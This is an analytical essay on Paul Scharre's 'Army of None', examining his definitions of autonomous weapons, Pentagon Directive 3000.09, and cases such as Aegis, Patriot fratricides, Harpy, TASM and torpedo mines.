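# Paul Scharre's account in "Army of None" of autonomous weapons already in service

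## What the book claims and how it defines an autonomous weapon

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) is about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who served on a sniper team in Afghanistan. He later worked as a civilian policy analyst at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the 2012 US policy on autonomy in weapons. In 2014 he began running the Ethical Autonomy Project at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Much of the book looks ahead to drone swarms, a possible arms race and the campaign for a ban, but it is based on a claim about weapons that armed forces already had in 2018. That claim depends heavily on how Scharre defines his terms, which he does in chapters 2 and 3.

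### Three dimensions of autonomy

In chapter 2, Scharre defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task on its own. Pentagon planning documents had placed machines on a single scale from less to more autonomous. Scharre thinks one scale is not enough, because people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the task the machine performs, its relation to its human user, and the sophistication of its decision-making. A machine can rank high on any of these and low on the others.

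Scharre argues that it makes no sense to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A modern car brakes by itself in an emergency while the driver steers, and even in a fully self-driving car the passenger picks the destination. Tasks also differ in what happens when the machine gets them wrong. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), an earlier paper that contains most of this scheme, compares a land mine with a toaster. Both use a simple mechanical switch and run without help once someone has set them, and the mine is more dangerous only because of its task.

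Scharre uses thermostats to illustrate levels of sophistication. An old mechanical thermostat is "automatic" because it turns on the heat when the room gets cold. A programmable one is "automated" because it also takes the day and hour into account, though a trained user can still predict what it will do. People tend to reserve "autonomous" for machines whose goal they know but whose particular actions they cannot predict. Scharre puts little weight on these labels and observes that users start calling such a machine merely automated once they get to know it.

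The relation between human and machine matters most for the rest of the book. Scharre describes the machine as running through a loop of sensing its surroundings, deciding what to do and acting. In semiautonomous operation, the machine stops partway and waits for a person to approve the next step, so the human is "in the loop". In supervised autonomous operation, the machine completes the loop by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the human is "on the loop". In fully autonomous operation, nobody can intervene once the machine is running, so the human is "out of the loop".

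Scharre's example is his own Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that tended to shut itself in the bathroom. When he was at home he could free it, so it was operating under supervision. When he was out it was fully autonomous, and he would come back to find only the bathroom clean. The machine and its software were the same in both cases, but he could step in only when he was at home. The categories therefore describe how a machine is being used, and one machine can move between them.

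A weapon's classification can depend on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, describes the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That would put a human in the loop and make the Altius, as used, a semiautonomous weapon.

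### The engagement and the weapon system

In Chapter 3, Scharre uses "engagement" to mean the task of searching for a target, detecting it, deciding to attack it, and attacking it. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that performs all of these steps by itself after a person has activated it. If a person chooses the specific target or group of targets, the weapon is semiautonomous, even if everything else is automated.

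Scharre applies the test to the whole weapon system, which includes the sensor that finds the target, whoever or whatever decides to attack, and the munition (or laser) that does the damage. He classes the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile with its own radar, as semiautonomous because the aircraft's radar finds the enemy plane and the pilot decides to shoot. The missile looks quite autonomous only when considered alone, since it steers itself and the pilot cannot call it back. The parts of a system can also be in different places. For example, a patrol aircraft may spot an enemy ship and pass its position to a friendly ship, which launches the missile.

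Scharre counts the parts of a weapon system together for a practical reason. A homing munition, which senses a target and steers itself to it, can search only briefly and over a small area. Firing one without already knowing of a target would waste it, so someone else has to do the searching. A loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy circles over a wide area and looks for targets itself, so Scharre treats it alone as a complete weapon system.

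The definition is clear in central cases, but borderline cases depend on how specific a "specific group of targets" has to be. The Pentagon's current policy gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example. Just Security describes a case this example doesn't settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for tanks one at a time, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose. Scharre's account has the same gap, because he also lets a person choose a group but gives no rule for how far it can spread before that choice no longer applies.

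### Freedom, intelligence and the person who presses the button

Scharre holds that the deciding feature of an autonomous weapon is "freedom, not intelligence", where freedom means how long and how widely the weapon may look for targets without a person choosing them. His evidence is that fully autonomous weapons are old and fairly simple. In the 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship missile that could fly a search pattern and attack Soviet ships it found, with computing power that nobody today would call intelligent. Making a homing missile much better at recognizing the ship its crew selected does not make it autonomous, because the crew still chooses the target.

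Intelligence will affect how many weapons meet Scharre's definition in future, although it is not part of the definition. Commanders are reluctant to give much freedom to a weapon that cannot tell a warship from a freighter, and Scharre expects better target recognition to make autonomous targeting practical in more situations.

In Scharre's terms, a weapon that picks its own targets within a wide area has its human out of the loop, unless someone can still intervene. Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, describes such a weapon differently in chapter 6. He told Scharre that there is "always going to be a man or woman in the loop", because a human has launched the weapon and specified the types of target. His view is close to the objection that no weapon is ever autonomous because a person always starts it.

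Scharre answers the point in chapter 3. People design, build, test and switch on every machine. In one of the *Terminator* films, a general presses a key to start Skynet, the artificial intelligence that then sets about exterminating humanity. If pressing the key counted as control, Skynet would be under human control and no machine would be autonomous. The useful question is how much freedom the system has after someone activates it. As a point about definitions, this seems right to me, because a category that nothing could ever belong to is useless. But it doesn't refute Work's underlying view that a commander who has judged and accepted the risks in an area has made the decision that matters. No definition can settle whether such a decision is good enough.

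### The claim in three parts

With these terms in hand, the book's claim about existing weapons comes apart into three statements, each with its own evidence.

Automation is widespread in weapons. Machines find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the munition. Homing torpedoes date back to 1943. With most of these weapons, a person still decides what to attack.

Scharre writes in chapter 3 that at least thirty countries have supervised autonomous defenses ("more than thirty" in the introduction). These systems, such as Aegis on warships and Patriot on land, can shoot down incoming missiles or aircraft by themselves while a crew watches.

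Scharre writes that fully autonomous weapons are "not in wide use", although a few systems qualify. Later in chapter 3, he asks why there are not more loitering munitions that search for and attack targets with no human involved, and counts only one in service, the Harpy.

The figure of thirty countries is older than the book. Scharre and Horowitz gave it in 2015, based on their own research, and the book seems to repeat it with a different emphasis. In the 2015 paper, they wrote that autonomous weapons, however defined, "generally do not exist today", and warned that a definition that included large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. In the book, Scharre says outright that the supervised defenses are autonomous weapons. On that usage, some thirty countries have autonomous weapons, and only the fully autonomous ones are scarce. Anyone who cites the book for the statement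 that autonomous weapons are already in service should say whether they mean supervised air defenses, which are common, or fully autonomous weapons, which amount to a single loitering munition.

The book's claim that these weapons are rare depends more than its other claims on when it was written. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

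### How the categories match the Pentagon's directive

Scharre's categories are close to those of the policy he helped to write. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time. Because Scharre worked on both the book and the directive, their agreement is not independent support for either. Their vocabulary differs, though, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Its general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment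 over the use of force".

The directive adds an approval procedure. Three classes of weapon, all of types US forces already used, need only the ordinary approvals for buying military equipment. Anything else needs the consent of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before it enters service.

| Weapon and use | Scharre's category | Approval under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|
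| Attacks only targets that a person has selected | Semiautonomous | Ordinary |
| Selects targets itself, under supervision, to defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack; may not select people as targets | Supervised autonomous | Ordinary |
| Selects targets itself, under supervision, for any other use of physical force | Supervised autonomous | Senior review |
| Selects targets itself and uses physical force, with nobody able to intervene | Fully autonomous | Senior review |
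| Acts against equipment by nonlethal, nonphysical means, such as some kinds of jamming | Supervised or fully autonomous | Ordinary |

The exemption for supervised weapons is thus narrower than Scharre's category. A supervised weapon sent out to hunt enemy vehicles would still need the senior review, as would a defensive one that selected people as targets. The directive also requires that a semiautonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle not start choosing targets by itself if its radio link fails. It does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

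Frank Kendall told Scharre in an interview for chapter 6 that no weapon had yet come close to triggering the directive's review. Kendall was then under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, one of the three officials whose consent the directive required. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson also said that no weapon had had to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023), which noted two possible explanations. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or some program had received a waiver. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. Kendall's remark favors the first explanation. It also supports Scharre's view that fully autonomous weapons are rare, but only for the United States. It does not show how many supervised defenses exist, because those in the usual defensive role never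 needed the review.

The remark may no longer be true. On January 25, 2023, the Department of Defense replaced the 2012 text with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). That August, a senior defense official said that the process under the directive had started and that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

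The 2023 revision left the approach mostly as it was. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for program managers and a working group to coordinate reviews, but no major new limits on what the military may develop. It quoted Horowitz, Scharre's co-author from 2015 and by then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, as calling the revision ["not a major policy change"](#). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons, also found that the revision did not radically change the original.

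A larger change may be coming. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed schedule for revision. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking in particular about any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

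A Senate panel has approved a bill that would write parts of the directive into law and define what "human judgment" requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and include a way to intervene or end an attack. Read literally, the bill would permit weapons with a human on the loop and prohibit those with a human out of the loop, a distinction the directive has never made.

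## Defensive systems that fire under human supervision: Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

Most of the weapon types that Scharre calls autonomous are defenses against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. In chapter 3 he traces them to the spread of guided missiles. Most rounds in an unguided barrage miss, so the crew of a ship or base could often wait for it to end. Guided missiles usually hit, so the defender has to shoot them down. An attacker can fire a salvo that arrives faster than people can approve shots, so armed forces let a computer fire in such an attack, under human supervision. People set the rules beforehand, such as which kinds of threat to attack and which to ignore.

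### What the figure of thirty countries counts

A 2015 paper by Scharre and Horowitz, the source of the book's figure, names exactly thirty countries that "employ or have in development" at least one supervised defensive system. The book says that at least thirty countries "currently employ" such systems, so it counts countries that were still developing one as already having one.

The list covers three kinds of equipment: air and missile defenses such as Aegis and Patriot, short-range defenses against rockets and mortar rounds, and devices on armored vehicles that shoot down incoming anti-tank rockets. A country with any of these is on the list, whether or not it lets the system fire by itself. But Scharre's categories depend on how a weapon is used, so a Patriot battery that waits for human approval is semiautonomous. The figure is best read as the number of countries that had, or were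 building, a weapon that could fire on its own under supervision.

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) also surveyed such weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They mapped the countries with air defenses separately from those with vehicle protection systems or robotic sentry guns, and their air defense map includes "semi-automatic" systems as well as "automatic" ones, so a total from that map would not directly check Scharre's count of thirty countries. But their general findings support Scharre. They found that existing weapons able to pick and attack targets alone were mostly defensive, worked under human supervision, and were meant to fire by themselves only when people would be too slow.

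### Limits on their use

Scharre stresses that armed forces have used these systems narrowly, to protect ships, vehicles and bases with people in them from immediate attack. The operators are on the spot, so in principle they could physically disable a machine that stopped responding to their commands. The systems generally shoot at objects rather than people. A South Korean sentry gun that targets people may be an exception, but Scharre and Horowitz note that sources disagree on whether it can fire without approval.

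The limits offer less protection than they may seem to. An aircraft counts as an object, but it usually has people in it. Scharre and Horowitz also concede that the system's crew may not have time to prevent a wrong shot. The crew can stop the system from firing again, but that doesn't protect the pilot targeted by the first missile.

Phalanx, which the book only names, shows how little time a supervisor can have. It is a radar-guided Gatling gun that serves as a warship's last defense, at a range of about a mile. In automatic mode, its radar searches for contacts and its computer uses their speed and course to work out whether they threaten the ship. The gun then tracks the threat and fires, while the radar follows both the target and the bullets so that the computer can correct the aim. The system keeps firing until it assesses that the target is destroyed, then goes back to searching.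 The crew can also set Phalanx to wait for a command before it fires. But a missile flying at close to the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds, so a supervisor can probably help most by turning off automatic mode before a friendly aircraft comes near.

### Aegis

Aegis is the combat system of more than eighty US warships. It connects a ship's radar to its weapons through a computer called Command and Decision. For chapter 10, Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Aegis has four settings for attacking a target:

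| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the objects that the radar has detected | Carries out the engagement directly |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Must still act before a missile launches |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets the set criteria | Can intervene to stop the engagement |

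Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. A ship can also use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

The Navy calls the rules that govern these settings "doctrine". A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted specialists starts writing them months before a deployment, based on the expected missions and threats, and the captain approves them. Only the captain, or a watch officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate them. Galluch said he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no doctrine active, as long as he had it tested and ready. He would want the automation when missiles came in from several directions at once, because the watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats and can miss things.

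The Fire Inhibit Switch, a separate hardware control, prevents any launch until someone inserts a key and turns it from red to green. When a ship reaches a new area, its crew activates the doctrine with the key at red to see whether normal local traffic would cause the system to fire.

Galluch's sailors demonstrated the settings for Scharre on simulated targets. A manual launch took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. For Auto-Special, they kept the key at red until a target appeared. Galluch then told them to turn it to green, the computer fired within a few seconds, and an officer immediately turned the key back to red. In the last run, they let the computer fire and then destroyed its missile in flight. Scharre had expected to see people hand over control, but he concluded that they did not trust the automation at all and were not supposed to.

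The sailors were more careful than Auto-Special requires, though. Because the officer turned the key only after the target had appeared, a person had in effect approved the shot. In a mass attack, for which Galluch would want Auto-Special, the key would presumably have to stay at green, and the crew could stop only the shots it had time to notice.

Aegis crews have a particular reason to be careful because an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an airliner on July 3, 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian F-14 fighter and the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off in close succession from the same airport. The crew confused the two on its screens. The fighter turned away, while the airliner followed its normal route toward the ship. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings, and the captain ordered the crew to fire. All 290 people on the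 airliner died.

Scharre blames human error and thinks more automation might have helped. The airliner was on a commercial route and broadcasting its identification signal, so a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired at it. This is plausible, but it depends on the crew having written good rules for a situation they had never been in. Scharre himself says later in the chapter that the crew's daily operations could not have prepared them for the complexities of combat.

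### Patriot and the losses of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defense against aircraft and missiles. In manual mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In auto-fire mode, the system attacks any threat that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. A battery can use different modes for ballistic missiles and other threats, and in both modes the crew can abort a missile in flight. Chapter 9 is largely about two fratricides (mistaken attacks on one's own side or allies) during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

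The first victim was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait in late March. The Patriot battery there had older equipment than its crew had trained on, and the equipment could not exchange data with the rest of the battalion. Because the Tornado was descending, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. For unknown reasons, the Tornado was not sending the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal it should have been sending. The battery could not have read it anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes.

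The crew's screen showed a missile heading for their radar. The officer in charwas a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. She radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but they may not have been in a position to see it. With seconds left, her crew decided to fire. The computer had misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the two men aboard died. Investigators cleared the lieutenant. Her battery made four of the war's nine successful intercepts of ballistic missiles, the first of them on the night before the Tornado was shot down.

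The Army then ordered Patriot units to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles. Units also had to keep their launchers on "standby", so that nothing could fire until someone switched them to "operate". But they could still use auto-fire against ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc and which nobody expected the computer to confuse with aircraft.

On April 2, a Patriot battery on the road to Baghdad detected a false ballistic missile track, probably caused by interference from another Patriot radar nearby. The commander ordered the launchers to "operate", and because the battery was in auto-fire mode for ballistic missiles, two interceptors launched immediately. They flew to where the missile should have been, turned on their seekers and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was broadcasting the correct IFF signal, and the Patriot's radar showed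 his jet as an aircraft. Both interceptors hit the jet and killed him.

Scharre says of these fratricides that humans were "in the loop" but did not question the machine enough. That describes the Tornado case, but in the F/A-18 case the battery was in what he calls the supervised autonomous mode, and the humans' part was to take off a safety. By his definition, only the F/A-18 was shot down by a weapon operating autonomously. The sequence is also uncomfortably close to the demonstration at Dahlgren, where someone saw a target, released a safety and let the computer fire, though the instructors had put that target there deliberately.

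### Did the crews trust the machine too much?

Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units. Army researchers called the problem automation bias, which they defined as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Scharre adopts this diagnosis, but it doesn't fit well with his own account of the two nights. The lieutenant did question what she saw, and nothing available to her suggested a friendly aircraft. Scharre writes that the second crew could not have known that the missile it saw was not real. It is hard to say what a more skeptical operator would have done in either case.

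The diagnosis fits the organization better. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, yet the Army had neither fixed the fault nor included it in operators' training. The interference behind the false track, however, came as a surprise. Scharre therefore claims only that greater vigilance could have prevented the Tornado loss "at the very least".

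He also reports that 25 percent of Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable". He counts twelve engagements, made up of nine successful ones against Iraqi ballistic missiles and three fratricides. In the third fratricide, however, an American F-16 fired a radar-seeking missile at a Patriot battery the day after the Tornado loss and knocked out its radar, without hurting anyone. Patriots fired in only eleven of the engagements, and two of those, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

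Both percentages cover only the times Patriots fired, which were few. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, looked at the same record and called Patriot a "substantial success" in missile defense. It attributed the fratricides to the huge number of encounters between batteries and aircraft, which made even very improbable failures likely to happen sometimes. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the initial phase of the war, so Patriots shot down about one in 20,000. Scharre puts the possible encounters in the millions, apparently by multiplying the sorties by the sixty or so batteries. The real number must be far lower, since most aircraft never came near most batteries, but the Board's argument does not depend on so large a number. A system can be very unlikely to endanger any one flight even when friendly aircraft make up a troubling share of what it shoots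 down.

### Careful Aegis crews and trusting Patriot crews

Scharre presents the Aegis community as the opposite of the Patriot community of 2003. Aegis crews write their own rules for each deployment, while Patriot operators chose from a few modes that engineers had programmed years before. Galluch had eighteen years of experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he took command of one.

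John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's three-year review after the fratricides, told Scharre that the difference would be hard to remove. Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and get constant feedback. Patriot crews mostly watch their screens, even when deployed, and they train in what Hawley called a "sham environment". The Army also judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages them from making the training harder. Hawley doubted that the Army could ever "insist upon the kinds of rigor that these systems require".

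The comparison isn't quite fair to Patriot, because it compares Patriot crews at war with Aegis crews who were mostly at peace. Scharre half acknowledges this when he writes that the Aegis community has managed its system safely "at least during peacetime". He also writes that nothing like the Vincennes disaster had happened in almost thirty years. After the book came out, Aegis ships fought for a long period in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement attacked them with drones and missiles.

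On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had tagged the two jets as "unknown". Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share data, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting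 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile, and that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was not working.

Investigators did not name automatic firing as a cause. They mostly blamed the captain, who decided to shoot, so the ship was probably not relying on Auto-Special. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, and does not mention automation. But Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is close to automation bias. The technology itself was also at fault. The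 War Zone reports that a Navy officer said the IFF software problem also affected other types of ship, and that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown.

The Gettysburg case weakens the contrast between the two communities, because an Aegis crew in combat also accepted a false picture from its equipment. It fits Scharre's explanation for the contrast better. He attributes the Navy's good record to long practice in familiar conditions, and warns that crews lose such practice in war. The Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, reported that a German warship in the Red Sea also fired at its own side that year, launching two missiles of the same type at an American drone and missing.

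The most prominent recent accident that commentators have blamed on Patriot may not have involved the system. On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot and treated the case as a warning about AI.

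Other reports suggest that a pilot was responsible. The War Zone relayed a Wall Street Journal story in which three people familiar with initial reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cited a similar account from Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources and noted that the US command had not confirmed it. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported that in June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their own raid on a base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire the missiles, the case is not evidence about Patriot's automation. Such mistakes can happen without an automated air defense system. On December 4, 2026, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East through what the military called "incorrect targeting", according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips,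 2026).

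## Weapons that search for their own targets, and weapons that come close: Harpy, torpedo mines and homing missiles

Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx attack incoming targets while a crew watches. Most of the weapons that Scharre calls fully autonomous search for their targets, and nobody can stop them after launch. Such weapons are rare, as Scharre thinks, only if we exclude homing munitions, which armed forces everywhere use.

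### Homing munitions and the attack dog

Many homing munitions are "fire and forget", which means that nobody can call them back. In chapter 3, Scharre points out that the same is true of stones, arrows and bullets. The important point for him is that a person has already chosen the target. He compares a homing munition to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect", as opposed to a wild dog that attacks whomever it likes. In the New York Times, *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (Lipton, 2023) applies the comparison to two American missiles, the AMRAAM and the Harpoon.

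The Harpoon anti-ship missile is a good example for this comparison. In one mode it flies a zigzag path with its seeker (the sensor that finds the target) off, so it passes other ships without attacking them. The seeker turns on only where the crew expects the target to be.

The AMRAAM is a harder case. Pilots can launch it at enemy aircraft before its radar has locked onto anything, a tactic they call going "maddog". Scharre and Horowitz explain that a missile launched this way has no data on any particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, turns on its radar and goes after the first target it detects that fits its settings. The pilot has to launch it so that only the intended aircraft are in view when the radar comes on.

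The people who launch a homing weapon can be wrong about what it will hit. Germany's early homing torpedoes steered toward the noise of propellers, and Scharre writes that two German submarines sank in the winter of 1943–44 when their own torpedoes circled back on them. Crews began to dive immediately after firing and then go silent.

Scharre and Horowitz's formal definition allows for such accidents by classifying a weapon according to the targets it is "intended" to attack, so a missile that hits the wrong aircraft is still semiautonomous. But a pilot who fired an AMRAAM into a patch of sky without knowing of any aircraft there would be using it as an autonomous weapon, though not a very effective one. The category therefore depends partly on what the pilot knows. Scharre and Horowitz come close to saying this when they advise considering a weapon's doctrine and procedures as well as its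 technical specifications.

### HARM and Harpy

Scharre illustrates the difference between homing and loitering munitions by comparing two anti-radar weapons, the American homing missile HARM and the Israeli loitering munition Harpy. HARM has a range of about 90 kilometers and a top speed of about 1,200 kilometers per hour, so it is in the air for roughly four and a half minutes. Harpy has a range of 500 kilometers and a top speed of 185 kilometers per hour, from which Scharre and Horowitz calculated a flight time of at least 2.7 hours (the book says "over two and a half hours"). Harpy can stay in the air more than thirty times as long as HARM.

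These figures are rough because the book's table gives total flight times as "time to search", and either weapon uses some of its flight to reach the area. But the difference is so large that this hardly matters. A HARM is wasted if no radar is operating where it arrives, so its crew needs to know of a particular radar before launch, while a Harpy crew needs only an area where there may be radars. The Harpy crew decides to destroy any enemy radar in that area, and the Harpy selects which one to attack without anyone's approval.

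Scharre lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers of Harpy, and adds that China has reportedly copied it. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the weapon to the 1982 war in Lebanon, when Israel used radar-seeking missiles and decoy drones very successfully against air defenses.

Loitering does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. *Army of None* classes loitering munitions as semiautonomous if an operator has to approve the target by radio, and most loitering munitions work this way, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, however, reports that Scharre defines loitering munitions as a type of fully autonomous weapon.

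### The missile the US Navy did not want to fire

The US Navy had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM, in service from 1982 to 1994. Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. A ship or submarine would launch it over the horizon toward a place where Soviet ships might be, and it would search for their radar signatures. The Navy never fired it in combat.

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". TASM could fly farther than the launching ship's sensors could see, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. By the time the missile arrived, the target could have moved. Half an hour after being spotted, a ship traveling at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of where it was seen, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the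 area is four times as large. TASM could search an area that size, but it could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship, and the wider it searched, the more likely it was to hit the wrong ship. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but were unlikely to approve a launch in anything less.

McGrath also worried about wasting missiles. He had few and might need them the next day, so he would have wanted to know that a target was there before he fired. He most wanted a future weapon to have a data link, so that the crew could send new target information to the missile in flight.

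Scharre uses this interview to explain why fully autonomous loitering munitions stayed rare. Their main advantage is that a crew can launch them without knowing exactly where a target is, but this matters little if the crew won't launch an expensive weapon on a guess. In a 2014 post for his think tank, CNAS, Scharre had already noted that many countries build automatic defenses for armored vehicles, while only one wide-area search-and-attack weapon was in use.

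McGrath's reasons do not explain why Harpy sold. It probably sold because its targets are easier to identify. An air defense radar emits signals that a simple sensor can recognize and that merchant ships and civilian trucks do not emit. Tanks are harder to find because they emit no such signals, as Scharre notes of LOCAAS, an American tank-hunting munition that never entered service.

Germany and Britain also canceled autonomous loitering munitions. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the American, German and British cancellations to technical problems, cost and controversy over letting machines choose targets. They write that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. This objection could last longer than McGrath's, because better target recognition and cheaper weapons would resolve most of his concerns but would not give the Air Force the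 control it wanted.

### Mines and torpedo mines

An ordinary mine explodes without anyone's approval. If mines counted as autonomous weapons, such weapons would be extremely common. Scharre cites an estimate that more than 110 million land mines lay in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. He treats mines as an unusual case because they stay in one place and do not search. Scharre and Horowitz add that mines are simple enough to be predictable and that whoever lays them knows where they are. But Scharre calls mines "effectively unbounded in time" in C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*, and many have gone on killing people after a war has ended.

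An encapsulated torpedo mine is closer to Harpy. It is moored to the seabed and releases a homing torpedo when it detects a target. The American version, CAPTOR, had a published range of 8,000 yards, or 7.3 kilometers. If the torpedo could go that far in every direction, one mine covered about 168 square kilometers, whereas a ship has to pass over an ordinary mine to set it off. Scharre writes that these mines act "more like an autonomous weapon". The United States had retired CAPTOR by the time he wrote, leaving only the Russian PMK-2, which Russia and China used.

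Scharre and Horowitz went further in 2015 and named the PMK-2 alongside Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon. That makes two types in service, so the book's statement that there was "only one example in use" is true only of loitering munitions. Counting torpedo mines also casts doubt on the claim that TASM was first, because CAPTOR was in service throughout the 1980s and TASM entered service in 1982.

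### Sensor Fuzed Weapon, LRASM and Brimstone

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American bomb that can destroy a whole column of tanks. An aircraft drops a canister, which releases ten submunitions on parachutes. Each submunition fires rockets to climb and spin, then flings out four disks the size of hockey pucks. The forty disks use lasers and infrared sensors to search for vehicles below. When a disk detects a vehicle, it fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof, where the armor is thinnest.

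No person assigns each disk to a tank. Scharre writes that the weapon "defies categorization", but he treats it like a salvo of forty homing missiles. The disks spread over only several acres and can search for only a few seconds, so the crew has to know that a group of tanks is there. Because the crew has chosen the group, Scharre considers the weapon semiautonomous.

LRASM, an American anti-ship missile with a range of up to 500 nautical miles, drew attention because its maker, Lockheed Martin, advertised its autonomy. In chapter 4, Scharre reports that the company's website used the word "autonomous" three times until the New York Times ran a critical article in November 2014. Although the missile had presumably not changed, the company then replaced the word with "semiautonomous" in several places and later dropped that word too.

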